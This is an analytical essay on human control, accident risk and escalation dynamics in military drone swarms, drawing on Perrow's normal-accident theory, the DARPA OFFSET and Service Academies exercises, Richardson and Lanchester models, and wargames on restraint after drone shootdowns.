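Coordination by consensus gives every drone roughly the same picture, so the group has something like a full view without a planner. But the picture contains only the quantities the drones exchange, and agreeing on it takes time that a tightly coupled system may not have. The process also does not check whether the agreed value makes sense.

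Under emergent coordination, each drone reacts to what is near it without waiting for instructions. Perrow thought complex systems need this local freedom, but he wanted it for people who could work out what was happening.

### Goals from people, reactions from drones

Supporters of swarms can answer that the dilemma arises only when the same people have to do both jobs. *Critical Thinking with Paul Scharre* (Roght, 2017) quotes Scharre as wanting people to work "at the mission level" while robots carry out separate tasks. People would centrally set the same goals and limits for all the drones before takeoff. Each drone would then react within those limits faster than any person could, without having to wait for an order or disobey one. Armies already do something similar when a commander states the purpose of an operation and lets subordinates choose the method.

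This arrangement removes much of the delay, but it doesn't give drones a human subordinate's ability to notice that an order no longer makes sense and act on its purpose instead. The drone boat that capsized a towboat off California was free to act but couldn't tell that its distance rule no longer made sense. The towboat's captain could see that something was wrong but had no control over the drone.

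Software that interprets its surroundings more flexibly might cope with such a case. But if each drone can improvise, the designers of neighboring drones will find its behavior harder to predict, and the swarm may interact in new ways that nobody planned.

Limits work better than rules for how drones should react. A limit such as a ban on crossing a certain river contains the harm from a fault even if nobody understands the fault. Setting goals and limits in advance therefore helps restrict the damage an accident can do, though it does little to show what is going wrong during one.

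An emergent swarm also has no central point that collects data from the whole swarm. Each drone has information only about its own neighborhood, and an operator sees only the summary the interface provides. That summary can hide something important. For example, the headings in a circling flock cancel out, so their average doesn't show that the flock is circling.

### Authority that moves, as on an aircraft carrier

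Researchers on high reliability organizations argue that an organization can combine central and local control. Todd La Porte and Paula Consolini studied American aircraft carriers, where the Navy's chain of command governs ordinary work. When flight operations speed up, authority moves to the people who know the task, whatever their rank, and it returns to the hierarchy when they slow down. Even the lowest-ranking sailor can abort a landing.

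Leveson, Dulac and colleagues, in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, explain why it is safe to let a sailor call off a landing. The sailor's decision can only make the situation safer, because the sky around a carrier is usually almost empty and the pilot can fly another circuit. The same decision is riskier at a busy airport, where pilots who broke off a landing have come too close to aircraft that they couldn't have known were taking off from a perpendicular runway. Leveson and colleagues conclude that local decisions are safe if the people making them have information about the whole system, or if designers have separated its parts so that one decision doesn't affect the others.

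A swarm that uses a central planner when it has bandwidth and decides locally when it doesn't resembles an aircraft carrier whose crew works differently as the tempo changes, but authority shifts for different reasons. The carrier's crew defers to whoever knows most, whereas drones in a jammed swarm decide for themselves because the planner can't reach them, even though each drone probably has less information than the planner had.

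The permission to abort transfers better to drone swarms. Designers could let any drone break off an attack on its own judgment but let none start one. This works only if the drone has a safe state to move to. A lone quadcopter over an empty field can climb away, but in a dense formation it may climb into another drone's path, the same problem as at airports. A fixed-wing drone that carries explosives and is running out of power may have no safe state. Engineers could give each drone its own escape altitude before launch, but that is a central decision about the whole swarm, which local judgment can't replace.

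Carriers also have advantages that swarms lack. La Porte and Consolini described organizations that know almost everything technical about their work. Leveson and colleagues add that carrier aviation has seen only a few major changes in nearly 75 years, and that the researchers observed it in peacetime. Swarm software changes far more often, and users will want to fly swarms in wartime. Carriers are therefore good evidence that people can combine central and local authority after long practice with a stable technology, but weak evidence that an army could do so with a swarm it received last year.

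### One person and a hundred robots

However much the drones decide for themselves, a person has to set their goals and watch the result. According to Scharre, a person who gives each vehicle its own tasks can manage only a single-digit number of them, just as an Army fire team leader can manage three soldiers but not 20. If the person instead gives one task to the whole swarm, he says its size is "basically limitless." The single-digit limit is plausible because one operator can serve only six drones if each needs ten seconds of attention every minute. An operator who checks each of 100 drones once every ten minutes has six seconds for each.

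An interface can let an operator direct any number of robots with one command. *Scale-Invariant Specifications for Human-Swarm Systems* (2022) describes one in which the operator uses touchscreen gestures to show how the swarm should spread out. The interface sends this target distribution to every rover, and the operator follows the swarm's progress on plots and a map.

That work was part of OFFSET, a program of the Pentagon's research agency DARPA that tested swarms in mock towns on Army bases. The best evidence on how many robots one person can supervise comes from the program's final exercise, at Fort Campbell in November 2021, which Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) studied in *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* The swarm's commander wore a virtual reality headset and could not see the real robots. To send them out, the commander started a plan the team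 had prepared or chose a "tactic" from a menu, such as searching the outside of a building. In an interview published by Oregon State University as *How many robots can a single human supervise?*, Adams compares this to a quarterback choosing a play and adjusting it slightly.

Control was mostly centralized. A central program called the dispatcher usually picked the nearest suitable robots for each tactic, but the robots planned their own routes and called for replacements when their batteries ran low.

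Sensors recorded the commander's heart rate, breathing, posture and voice, along with the noise in the room. Every five seconds, an algorithm combined these into a workload score between 0 and 100, and 60 or more counted as overload. Over 12 shifts, 377 of the 12,181 usable scores, about 3%, reached that level. The longest unbroken overload lasted four minutes and 15 seconds, during trouble with the radio network. Adams and colleagues conclude that one person can supervise 100 robots.

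The evidence for this is narrow. Only two people served as commander, and both helped build the system. On the day with the most overload, the commander sent out 74 different real vehicles in the first 35 minutes, and the count reached 103 only after the team added 30 simulated ones. The headset had no eye tracker, so the visual part of the score came from a model of a person supervising a single aircraft. Stress also seems to have raised the scores by raising the heart rate, so they may be too high in some places and too low in others.

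The "single human" also had colleagues who changed batteries, watched for safety, ran the dispatcher and passed on instructions. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023), from another OFFSET team, describes five human roles around one swarm, including a commander who plans the mission without directly controlling the robots, a swarm operator and an engineer who looks after the swarm's health. A military unit that assigned one soldier per swarm based on the Fort Campbell result would probably be short of people.

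The workload score also can't show whether the commander understood what was happening. Starting a prepared plan took little effort, but one commander said that a single wrong signal could have very bad consequences, and that the interface offered no real way to amend the plan afterward. When the network slowed down, the positions on the display were at least half a minute out of date, but the team kept assigning tasks. "We were flying blind," the commander said. A drone flying at 10 m/s covers 300 m in half a minute.

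Commanders could handle 100 robots as long as they didn't have to attend to individual ones. Their workload rose most when the automation didn't do what they needed. For example, the dispatcher's automatic selection didn't distinguish real drones from simulated ones, so a commander once had to pick out the simulated ones by hand, knowing that a mistake could endanger the safety crew.

Losing a few drones may not make a swarm easier to supervise either. In *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload* (2026), 34 people monitored simulated drone swarms whose size changed between episodes. Small changes hardly affected their performance. But after a small decrease, participants still felt the higher workload of the larger swarm, while large changes in either direction seemed to reset their sense of workload. Because the size changed between episodes, losing drones mid-mission could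 have a different effect, probably a more stressful one.

### When the system takes over from a tired operator

Some developers want the division of work to change with the operator's condition. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (Longo, 2026) reviews the ethics of human-swarm teams in disaster response for STEADFAST, a Dutch research project developing such "adaptive autonomy." The system estimates the operator's mental load, for instance from brain signals, and takes over tasks when the load gets too high. Adams and colleagues report that a similar arrangement improved performance in an earlier laboratory experiment where people supervised one simulated aircraft.

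Letting the system take over decisions when the operator is overloaded is the closest swarm equivalent to shifting authority as the tempo changes, but the direction of the shift is worrying. An operator is likely to be overloaded when something unexpected happens, so the system would take decisions away from the only participant who might understand what is happening. It also adds a feedback loop, since the swarm's behavior affects the operator's workload, which then changes how the swarm behaves. Having the system take over only routine work, such as battery changes, is much more useful because it gives the operator time to think.

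Longo also warns that operators can keep formal responsibility while losing the practical means to interrupt the system or disagree with it. Software has already filtered, combined and ranked the information they see. This argument comes from a literature review, not an experiment, but the commanders at Fort Campbell had a similar experience when their display fell behind.

### Commands that come too early

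Operators can also do harm by acting too soon. A swarm that coordinates through local rules needs time to settle after a command, and another command sent before then can disturb it. Researchers use the term "neglect benevolence" for cases where the swarm does better if the operator leaves it alone for a while.

Walker, Nunnally and colleagues (2012), in *Investigating Neglect Benevolence and Communication Latency During Human-Swarm Interaction*, had 21 people steer 40 simulated ground robots around a square 100 m wide in search of 40 targets. A target counted only if at least six robots detected it at the same time. The operator could broadcast a heading, stop the robots, or switch on rules that kept them from getting too close together or too far apart. Each time the operator broadcast a heading, every robot misread it by a random amount, and the robots then averaged their headings with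 their neighbors' to correct the errors.

Each person tried three versions of the task. One had no delay. In another, commands took ten seconds to arrive and the operator's picture was ten seconds old. The last had the same delays but showed where each robot would be by the time a command could take effect.

| Version | Average commands per person | Connectivity of the swarm (λ₂) | Targets found |
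|---|---|---|---|
| No delay | 27.8 | 0.084 | 19.9 |
| Delay of 10 s each way | 17.8 | 0.111 | 16.7 |
| Same delay, with predicted positions | 18.9 | 0.116 | 18.9 |

When operators had to wait before intervening, they gave fewer commands and the swarm stayed better connected. Walker and colleagues take this as evidence of neglect benevolence. It supports the idea only in part, because in this task the better-connected swarms found fewer targets, or at best about as many.

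Waiting can also finish a job sooner. Suppose a swarm is 100 m wide and contracting toward 20 m, closing the remaining difference at a rate of one tenth per second. The operator now wants it 40 m wide. If the operator gives the new command at once, the contraction slows, and the swarm needs 41 seconds to come within a meter of the right width. If the operator waits 14 seconds, the swarm will be passing through 40 m anyway, and the command only has to hold it there. If the operator waits 30 seconds, the swarm will have shrunk too far, and the job will take 58 seconds in total.

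*Neglect Benevolence in Human Control of Robotic Swarms* (Nagavalli, Luo and colleagues, 2014) proves that the effect exists for a class of mathematical systems and gives an algorithm for the best moment to act. It suggests that automated aids could find this moment, since people have trouble estimating it. A later experiment, reported in *Bounds of Neglect Benevolence in Input Timing for Human Interaction* (Nagavalli, Chien and colleagues, 2015), found that people can learn to approximate the best timing, and that displays showing how close the robots are to agreement can help.

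Launching many vehicles at once usually left some of them blocked by others, and the commanders usually waited for the vehicles to clear the blockages themselves. On November 16 at Fort Campbell, when important visitors were watching, the commander began giving extra orders early to get the swarm moving. More than half of the shift's overload fell in the 35 minutes before the visitors left. The data don't show whether the extra orders cleared the blockages any faster.

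Neglect benevolence makes Perrow's dilemma harder to resolve. Tight coupling calls for a quick decision from the center, but a quick decision may prolong the trouble in a swarm that needs time to settle. An operator who sees the group breaking up has to judge whether it is already recovering, which complexity makes difficult.

### How to stop a swarm without a center

People will most want to keep the decision to stop the drones. Drones with no central planner keep following their rules until a message reaches them or one of the rules ends the flight. Designers therefore have three basic tools: a radio link, a time limit and a boundary. They can also combine a link with a time limit by requiring each drone to receive permission at regular intervals to continue.

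The table gives the distance that a drone flying at 15 m/s could cover before it stopped, or began to.

| Way of stopping | What has to work | Distance covered |
|---|---|---|
| Stop command, with delays of 10 s each way as in Walker's simulation | Radio link to every drone | 300 m after the trouble begins, if the operator decides instantly |
| Permission renewed every 60 s | Each drone's clock | Up to 900 m after the last permission |
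| Time limit of ten minutes | Each drone's clock | Up to 9 km after launch |
| Boundary, with braking at 5 m/s² | Each drone's knowledge of its position | 22.5 m past the point where it begins to brake |

A stop command loosens coupling by letting a person interrupt a chain of failures, but only if the order arrives before the failure has spread. At Fort Campbell on November 17, in gusts of 45 km/h, some older quadcopters began falling almost immediately after the launch at 1:31 p.m. The commander could not send orders until the data link to the display worked again, and began calling the drones back six minutes after the launch. By comparison, a false value can spread through a fully linked group within seconds.

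The order also has to reach every drone. If each drone in a swarm of 100 has an independent 99% chance of receiving it, the chance that they all do is only 37%. Sending the order twice raises this to 99%, but jamming would probably block both attempts. Drones that miss the order keep flying among others that have stopped in the air. A link that can stop the whole swarm is also a common-mode connection, because one mistaken or forged message would end the mission for every drone.

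If a drone's permission to operate expires unless the operator renews it, a drone that loses its link will stop, which is much safer for bystanders. But an enemy could then stop the whole swarm just by jamming the operator's signal. Commanders who expect jamming will want each permission to last longer, which lets a faulty drone go farther before it stops.

A fixed time limit is the most loosely coupled of these safeguards. It needs no messages and doesn't link the drones, so one drone's faulty clock affects only that drone. But it tightens coupling by Perrow's other measure, the time available, because an operator who pauses the mission to think uses up some of the limit. Small drones already have such a limit in their batteries, which lasted only 10 to 20 minutes at Fort Campbell.

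A boundary separates the swarm from its surroundings but does little to separate the drones from each other. Coupling becomes tighter at the edge because the flock crowds together there. A boundary also depends on navigation, so a false satellite signal that shifts every drone's estimated position also shifts the boundary.

"Stop" also needs a definition. The interface at Fort Campbell had separate commands for stopping and for returning to the launch area. Recalling all the drones at once would crowd the air near the base, just as robots carrying objects home crowd the entrance. In the team's plans, the drones launched region by region, partly to lower the risk of collisions on the way out and back. A recall could follow the same order, although drones in the last region would then fly longer. The drones could also have slightly different time limits so that they don't all turn back at once.

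### Interacting controls and indirect information

Perrow's sign of multiple and interacting controls is weak in a scripted light show but strong in most of the arrangements proposed to get around his dilemma, because they all divide authority. At Fort Campbell, the operator, the prepared plan, the dispatcher and the robots' own navigation could all change where a robot went. In the exercise's last shift, two commanders shared the swarm and divided the town between them. Neither could see the other's orders before they went out, and one had to work out whether events near the dividing line came from their own commands or their colleague's. That commander felt more burdened than when working alone, while the other felt less burdened. Adaptive autonomy would add another control, which would depend on the operator's state of mind.

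Limits that work independently, such as a time limit set by a clock in each drone, add little interactive complexity. Designers can keep some authority with a person, and have fewer interactions, by giving that person a few simple powers, such as starting the mission, narrowing its area and ending it.

Nearly every swarm relies heavily on indirect information, with or without a central command. Drones track their neighbors through sensors and messages, and operators track the drones on a display that may lag. The main exception is a group of five within sight of its operator, as in Maryland. Better displays can help with known problems, such as headings that have not yet converged, but they can't help much when data stop arriving, which an enemy will try to cause.

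## When two opposing swarms react to each other

When two opposing swarms meet, the outcome depends on the rules of both, but each side's engineers know only their own, since the other side's are secret. Each swarm reacts to the other's movements, so the two form a single system with feedback between them. Nobody designed that system, and nobody can test it beforehand or switch all of it off.

Scharre's 2016 report contrasts a nuclear plant, which everyone who works there wants to run safely, with a weapon, which faces people who want it to fail. He lists ways that competition contributes to accidents. Each side has incomplete information, events move faster, and the two sides' systems interact in ways that neither anticipated. An enemy can also break into a system's software, feed the system false data, or exploit its predictable reactions, which Scharre calls behavioral hacking.

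An enemy can therefore exploit a swarm's predictability. Suppose every drone avoids collisions by keeping 20 m away from any other aircraft. An enemy who has noticed this rule can fly a few drones along the edge of the swarm and push it off course. Some researchers propose this kind of herding as a defense, and *Modeling Large-Scale Adversarial Swarm Engagements using Optimal Control* (2026) cites experiments with quadrotors that support the idea. A swarm could vary its reactions at random to avoid being herded, but then its own operator would also find it harder to predict.

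### The flash crash of 2010

Scharre draws his analogy for two such systems from the stock market. On May 6, 2010, the Dow Jones index lost nearly 10% within minutes. According to the first official report, an automated program carried out a large sale in 20 minutes that would normally have taken several hours. High-frequency trading programs, which buy and sell faster than people can react, responded to the sale, and prices fell rapidly.

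Later evidence complicated this account. In 2015, American prosecutors charged a trader in London with manipulating the market through such programs, and an official at the futures regulator held him partly responsible for the conditions that led to the crash. Scharre thinks several causes probably combined, as in a normal accident, and that behavioral hacking may have been one of them.

Regulators responded with circuit breakers, which halt trading when prices drop too quickly. A handful trip on an average day, and over 1,000 tripped on one day in August 2015. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law at the University of Pennsylvania sees them as a promising model for military AI. Scharre objects that war has no equivalent of the regulator who can impose them on a stock market.

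In an interview with the careers organization 80,000 Hours, Scharre describes what he calls a "flash war," in which swarms of thousands of drones on both sides would react to each other while people watched like coaches on the sidelines. He expects this to be several decades away. He thinks competition could push even armies that distrust the machines toward it, because the side that decides faster may win even if it decides badly.

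The analogy has limits besides the missing referee. Trading programs all receive the same prices, so a fall reaches all of them almost at once, but a drone reacts only to data from its sensors and neighbors. A market can also reopen the next morning with the same traders, while a spiral between swarms ends once the drones have destroyed each other.

### Two stable swarms that are unstable together

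The British scientist Lewis Fry Richardson wrote a pair of equations to describe arms races. They show how two sides that are calm on their own can provoke each other without limit:

x' = ky − ax

y' = lx − by

To apply them to swarms, let x be the number of drones one swarm has sent forward from its patrol area, and y the number the other has sent. Their rates of change are x' and y'. The numbers k and l measure how strongly each swarm responds to the other's advance, and a and b measure how quickly each withdraws its drones when nothing provokes it. The values below are invented for illustration.

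If the second swarm stays home, y is 0 and the first swarm's drones all return, however large k is. The first swarm will therefore always look stable in a test against an opponent that doesn't react. When both react, a small advance dies out only if kl is less than ab. With a = b = 1 and k = l = 0.8, kl is 0.64 and both advances die out. With k = l = 1.2, kl is 1.44 and both advances double every 3.5 units of time.

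Suppose one time unit is ten seconds, each swarm has 40 drones, and two from each side stray forward. After a minute, each side has about seven drones forward, which an operator could easily mistake for a routine skirmish. After two and a half minutes, both swarms have committed all 40.

Each side controls only part of what determines stability. A swarm with k = 0.8 is stable against an opponent like itself, but not against one with l = 1.5, because the product kl is then 1.2. Its engineers can't measure l in their own tests, and the enemy could change it overnight with a software update.

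One side can still stop the runaway alone by limiting its own response. If the first swarm in the example never sends more than ten drones forward, the second swarm's number settles at 12, because it sends 1.2 drones for each one it faces. But the first swarm then has ten drones against 12, and in some kinds of fighting even that small disadvantage matters a great deal.

### How a small lead grows

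The British engineer Frederick Lanchester described losses in battle with another pair of equations. In the simplest case, x and y are the drones still flying on each side, all drones are equal, and each disables c opponents per minute:

x' = −cy

y' = −cx

The rate of change of x² is 2xx' = −2cxy, and y² changes at the same rate, so x² − y² stays constant throughout the fight. This is Lanchester's square law. *Mathematical models of intergroup conflicts* (2008) gives the general version for sides that are not equally effective.

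If 100 drones fight 80, the difference between the squares of their numbers is 10,000 − 6,400 = 3,600, so the larger swarm has √3,600 = 60 drones left when the smaller has none. If each drone disables one opponent a minute on average, this takes 66 seconds.

According to *Modeling Competitive Dynamics with Heterogeneous Lanchester Equations* (2019), Lanchester's square law applies when both sides can aim or concentrate their fire, so that several drones can shoot at the same opponent. In a series of one-on-one duels, losses follow a linear law instead. Drones that ram their opponents come close to this case, because each hit destroys one drone on each side.

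| Drones left in the smaller swarm | Drones left in the larger swarm, aimed fire | Drones left in the larger swarm, ramming |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 100 | 100 |
| 60 | 85 | 80 |
| 40 | 72 | 60 |
| 20 | 63 | 40 |
| 0 | 60 | 20 |

With aimed fire, each drone the smaller swarm loses reduces its ability to destroy enemy drones, so its losses speed up relative to its opponent's. The swarm that limited itself to ten drones would lose all ten and destroy only about five of the 12 it faced. With ramming, it would destroy ten. This feedback therefore affects a swarm of cheap one-way drones less than a swarm armed with guns, and the commander of the one-way drones can hold some back at less risk.

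*The Wiener Path Integral Interpretation of the 3:1 Combat Rule* (2025) notes that researchers have applied Lanchester's model to battles such as Iwo Jima and Kursk, and that the model describes two isolated sides without reinforcements. The model also assumes that every drone can always find a target in range, which isn't true of a scattered swarm.

Clark and colleagues simulated a battle in which movement and range do matter. In the simulation, doubling the rate of fire was worth about 1.5 times as many drones, which is close to the figure of about 1.4 under the square law. But the simulation also had a threshold that Lanchester's equations lack. When the range of the defenders' weapons fell below a certain value, the attacking swarm's effective size rose by a factor of 10 to 100. Clark and colleagues think the threshold is probably related to the distance that the attackers try to keep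 from defenders. They point out that it was hard to foresee because the weapons' effect declines smoothly with distance.

A side that misjudges the enemy can therefore be far off in estimating how many defenders it needs. The formula gives about 83 defenders against 50 attackers if the weapons on both sides have the same rate of fire and the same range of six units. If the attackers' range is actually eight units, the number rises to about 130.

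### Swarm against swarm at Camp Roberts

The largest live contest between opposing swarms on the public record took place in April 2017 at Camp Roberts, California. In DARPA's Service Academies Swarm Challenge, students from the US military, naval and air force academies flew mixed swarms of quadcopters and small fixed-wing aircraft in a game of capture the flag. DARPA's *Service Academies Swarm Challenge Pushes the Boundaries of Autonomous Swarm Capabilities* (2017) describes the rules. Each match had two 30-minute rounds in a cube of airspace 500 m on a side. Teams scored by hitting aircraft with simulated weapons, by landing on the other team's flag, and by launching many aircraft quickly and keeping them in the air.

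| Match | Aircraft | Score | Simulated hits on aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air Force v Army | 20 v 20 | 58–30 | 13 v 6 |
| Navy v Army | 20 v 25 | 70–37 | 16 v 8 |
| Navy v Air Force | 25 v 25, plus 5 each in reserve | 86–81 | 19 v 18 |

The Navy beat a larger Army swarm and scored twice as many hits, so swarm size didn't decide that match. In the final, the lead changed four times, whereas in Lanchester's equations the side that is ahead stays ahead. But the scores are only a rough measure of combat because they include points for launches and flag landings. The teams could also change tactics between and during matches.

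The final is more useful as evidence about control. At the contest's largest size, with 60 aircraft in the air, the communications network was near its limits. Both teams had more trouble sending commands and updating their tactics, so the operators were losing influence over their swarms. The swarms were reacting to each other, but neither DARPA nor the organizers mention a runaway interaction in their accounts.

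Georgia Tech's *Student Teams Compete in Service Academies Swarm Challenge* (2017) describes how some of the aircraft chose targets. Under a rule called "Greedy Shooter," each went after the nearest enemy without coordinating with the others, so several might chase the same one. This rule had a 50% success rate in simulation. Another algorithm let the aircraft negotiate who would take which target. Every aircraft in the contest had the positions of all the others, which wouldn't be true in combat.

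### Trials in which only one side reacts

A later simulation shows how much such a targeting rule can matter. *Game-Theoretic Drone Swarm Defense* (Allen, 2026) simulated 10 to 16 drones defending several sites against 8 to 12 intruders that occasionally made evasive turns. A defender that caught an intruder was lost along with it. When each defender chased the nearest intruder, the defense stopped 80% of the intruders on average but stopped all of them in only 15% of the runs. These figures are consistent, because a defense with an independent 80% chance of stopping each of ten intruders would stop all ten only about 11% of the time.

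A rule that spread the defenders over all the intruders raised the share of complete successes to 94.6%, and Allen's own method raised it to 96.8%. This method treats the fight as a game and plans against intruders that evade as well as they can. It therefore doesn't depend on the enemy behaving in a particular way, which makes it a partial answer to behavioral hacking.

But the simulated intruders couldn't see the defenders, and each made its evasive turns on a schedule fixed at the start. In Richardson's terms, l was 0, so no runaway could occur however strongly the defenders reacted.

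*Critical Infrastructure Defense Against Aerial Swarms Under Sensing Uncertainty* (2026) tested a simulated defense that assumed attackers would take the fastest route against attackers that moved at random or in flanking arcs. In a representative run, the defense still intercepted every attacker. That shows some tolerance for wrong assumptions about the enemy, though one run isn't enough to estimate how often the defense would fail.

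Lockheed Martin's demonstration in September 2026 used real drones. Lockheed Martin (2026) says that a radar at an Army exercise detected an opposing swarm, and a truck-mounted launcher then automatically released defensive drones. The drones formed a three-dimensional "wall" in the swarm's path and reshaped it when the swarm moved or split. The company says the wall remained effective after two drones temporarily lost their connection. An operator then had to switch the drones to another mode before they could lock on to individual attackers.

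The company reports that the drones achieved such a lock, but it doesn't say how many interceptions they made or whether the opposing swarm reacted to the wall. If it didn't, this was another test in which only one swarm reacted to the other. An attacker who understood the wall could split off a few decoys to pull it sideways, or keep it moving until the drones' batteries ran low.

### Why a runaway between drones would stop

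Two swarms can't escalate forever. In the Richardson example, growth ends after two and a half minutes because neither side has any more drones to send. Batteries also run down, a one-way drone can attack only once, and a swarm that has to pursue its opponent may run out of range. If two swarms destroyed each other, the accident would be expensive, but it wouldn't be a catastrophe in Perrow's sense unless people were underneath or the drones also attacked something else.

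Some reactions also calm the fight. A swarm that retreats when outnumbered leaves its opponent facing fewer drones, with less reason to send more. But an opponent programmed to pursue will follow, as the defenders did in the simulation by Clark and colleagues.

The limit on the number of drones in a fight depends on the supply of replacements. If a launcher releases more drones whenever the radar detects a threat, the stock on the ground becomes part of the feedback loop, and the fight can continue until there are none left to launch. Requiring a person to approve each new wave would be an effective buffer. It would interrupt the supply without making drones already in the air wait, and it would need only one decision per wave, whereas approving individual attacks might need dozens.

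### From a drone fight to a conflict between states

A runaway between swarms would last minutes, while a war between states usually needs people to decide on further steps. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019) distinguishes two kinds of unintended escalation. In accidental escalation, a state does something it did not intend, because of a malfunction, a human mistake or incomplete control over its forces. In inadvertent escalation, it acts on purpose but doesn't know it is crossing a line the other side considers important. A fight that two swarms started by reacting to each other would be accidental, even if every drone worked properly, because neither government had control of it.

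Horowitz and colleagues note that accidents have often raised tension between countries without leading to escalation. That record comes largely from forces that people operated, though. Horowitz and colleagues also think the need to fight at machine speed and people's tendency to trust automated systems too much could raise the risk.

A fight between swarms could mislead the people who judge it afterward. Under the square law, a chance encounter between patrols of 100 and 80 drones destroys the smaller patrol and leaves most of the larger one intact, which might look like a planned attack. Recordings would help only if each government believed the other's.

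In *Artificial intelligence, drone swarming and escalation risks in future warfare*, Johnson worries more about the swarms themselves than about accidents. He argues that their combined speed, range, numbers and coordination could create "use-them-or-lose-them" situations between nuclear powers, in which each fears losing its weapons if it waits. That risk would exist even if the swarms never did anything unexpected.

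There is little evidence that automated platforms have any general effect on escalation. An article on The Forge, an Australian defense website, cites two analysts who concluded in 2018 that the effect was unclear. A later report by the research organization CNA describes such systems as likely to escalate conflicts, but the article criticizes it for offering few real cases.

### Time pressure and fixed sequences

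An opposing swarm strengthens one of Perrow's signs of tight coupling, that no delays are possible. If the larger swarm in Lanchester's example stopped firing for 15 seconds while its operator checked something, the 80 opponents, each disabling one drone a minute, would disable 20 drones. The two swarms would then be equal, with 80 drones each.

Before the swarms meet, the time pressure depends on how early each side detects the other. The intruders in Allen's simulation fly at about 50 m/s and the defenders at about 75 m/s. If a radar detects an intruder 10 km from the site it protects, a defender that takes off at once can meet it 6 km out. If the operator takes a minute to decide, they meet 4.2 km out, and the intruder needs 84 more seconds to reach the site, which may be enough for a second attempt. If the radar detects the intruder only 2 km away, the intruder reaches the site in 40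 seconds. A longer warning loosens the coupling, and an enemy can tighten it again by flying low or hiding behind hills.

Fixed sequences, another sign of tight coupling, are much less evident here. A defense must detect an attacker before assigning a drone to it, but the drones can take their targets in almost any order. Allen's coordinator reassigned targets whenever either side lost a drone, and Lockheed Martin's wall changed shape as the attack developed. The order becomes fixed only in the last seconds, when a drone has locked on and will either hit or miss.

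Drones that have not yet joined the fight give a swarm some slack. Both teams in the 2017 final had five aircraft circling in reserve. A swarm commander can do the same in war, as long as the software doesn't automatically send the reserve forward when the enemy advances.

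## Whether expendable drones make restraint easier or harder

A commander can keep drones in reserve, or let an enemy shoot some down without sending more, only if the losses are bearable. Attritable drones are meant to make losses bearable, but people disagree about whether that calms a conflict or escalates it. They disagree partly because they use "coupling" in two senses. Technical coupling concerns whether losing a drone disturbs the rest of the swarm, while political coupling concerns whether the loss pushes leaders to act.

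A swarm can be loosely coupled technically but tightly coupled politically, or the reverse. If an enemy shoots down 20 of 100 identical drones, the other 80 may close the gaps and carry on, while the government that sent them treats the shooting as an attack it has to answer. Or the enemy may destroy the only drone with a radar, which ends the mission without any minister hearing about it.

### Why a lost drone need not be avenged

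In October 2015 Turkey shot down a Russian drone that had strayed into its airspace. Russia publicly ignored the incident. A month later Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet, and Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria. *Wargame of Drones* (Lin-Greenberg, 2022) opens with these two cases and calls the pattern "remote-controlled restraint."

He gives two reasons to expect restraint after the loss of a drone. Leaders retaliate partly to prevent the next attack, and they have less to prevent when the loss is small. They also retaliate out of anger, which makes them more willing to take risks, and few people get angry over a wrecked machine. The price of the aircraft seems to matter much less than whether it had a crew. When Iran shot down a $130 million US Navy drone in 2019, the United States responded with a cyberattack instead of a strike, and President Trump stressed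 that nobody had been aboard.

Drones can also make restraint possible before any shooting starts. A helicopter crew approaching a suspicious truck may have to fire early to survive. A commander can order a drone to fly closer, look again and hold its fire, even if this means losing it. If such drones cost $2,000 each, losing ten to avoid one strike on the wrong truck would cost $20,000. But the advantage exists only if the commander's orders and the drone's software put holding fire ahead of saving the drone, so a rule that the drone defend itself by shooting back would remove it.

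### Seven wargames about a shootdown

Much else differed between the two 2015 incidents, so they can't show that the crew made the difference. Lin-Greenberg therefore ran the same simulated crisis several times, changing only the aircraft. He recruited 28 people with military experience, about half of whom had worked in air defense or drone operations, and divided them at random into seven teams of three to five. Each team played an American planning cell that had 30 minutes to draft a response for a senior commander.

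In the scenario, the fictional state of Katunia shoots down an unarmed American reconnaissance plane over a neighboring ally, and the wreck falls on Katunian soil. Four teams were told the plane was a Predator drone. The other three were told it was a crewed MC-12 and that all four people aboard had died.

| What the team lost | Teams | Teams that recommended military strikes | What they did about the wreck |
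|---|---|---|---|
| Drone | 4 | 0 | Two left it, one asked for it back, one would send forces only if the job was easy |
| Crewed aircraft | 3 | 3 | Two sent forces to recover the bodies, one asked for them through diplomats |

If the type of aircraft had made no difference and three of the seven teams had wanted strikes anyway, there would be a 1 in 35 chance that they were exactly the three with a dead crew. The result is therefore unlikely to be luck, but it gives little information about the size of the effect. Even if 30% of all such teams would strike over a lost drone, all four drone teams would decline about a quarter of the time.

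The discussions are more informative than the count. Players who had lost a drone joked, and one suggested sending Katunia a bill. The same team agreed, "We are not going to war over a Predator." After a crew was killed, an Army colonel declared that the gloves were off. But the teams that had lost a crew still chose limited targets, and one settled on a single missile site, which it would hit from friendly airspace.

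The teams that lost drones also worried more about looking weak than Lin-Greenberg had expected, and all of them responded. One moved its flights away from the border and asked for a public condemnation. Another raised the alert level of American forces and flew a second reconnaissance mission, and a third organized a show of force. The fourth threatened to strike if another drone was shot down and planned to send fighter jets along with future drones. That would put pilots back within range of the missiles, so a restrained response to the first loss would have made a second one more dangerous, because it could kill someone.

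Lin-Greenberg checked the result with a survey of 158 American officers, who chose one of five responses ranging from no action to a limited airstrike. On average they chose milder responses to the loss of a drone than to the loss of a crewed plane, even when the plane's pilot had been rescued. Officers seem to treat an attack on a crewed aircraft as a different kind of act, whether or not anybody dies.

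All the players and respondents were on the American side, and in real crises civilian leaders with voters to consider usually make the final decision. The players also faced a script rather than an opponent who could respond. The biggest limit on applying the findings to swarms is the scenario, which involved one unarmed drone that was in an ally's airspace and had harmed nobody.

### More missions and more losses

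In *Looking back to look forward*, political scientists Jacquelyn Schneider and Julia Macdonald examine earlier military technologies and conclude that autonomous systems may be most revolutionary in reducing the economic and political burdens of using force. Lower economic costs give a state mass, firepower and the ability to absorb losses. Lower political burdens help it manage domestic support and the risk of escalation. These reductions could make restraint easier or harder, because a government that can afford to lose drones can choose not to retaliate for their loss, but it can also send them more often.

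Lin-Greenberg cites studies in which American presidents, security officials and the public were all more willing to deploy drones than crewed aircraft. He also cites the argument that cheap drones make it easier to reopen frozen conflicts. An opposing proposal is that surveillance drones stabilize a crisis by revealing an opponent's preparations, so that neither side can surprise the other. Lin-Greenberg accepts that drones lead states to use force more often, but claims that each use is less likely to escalate.

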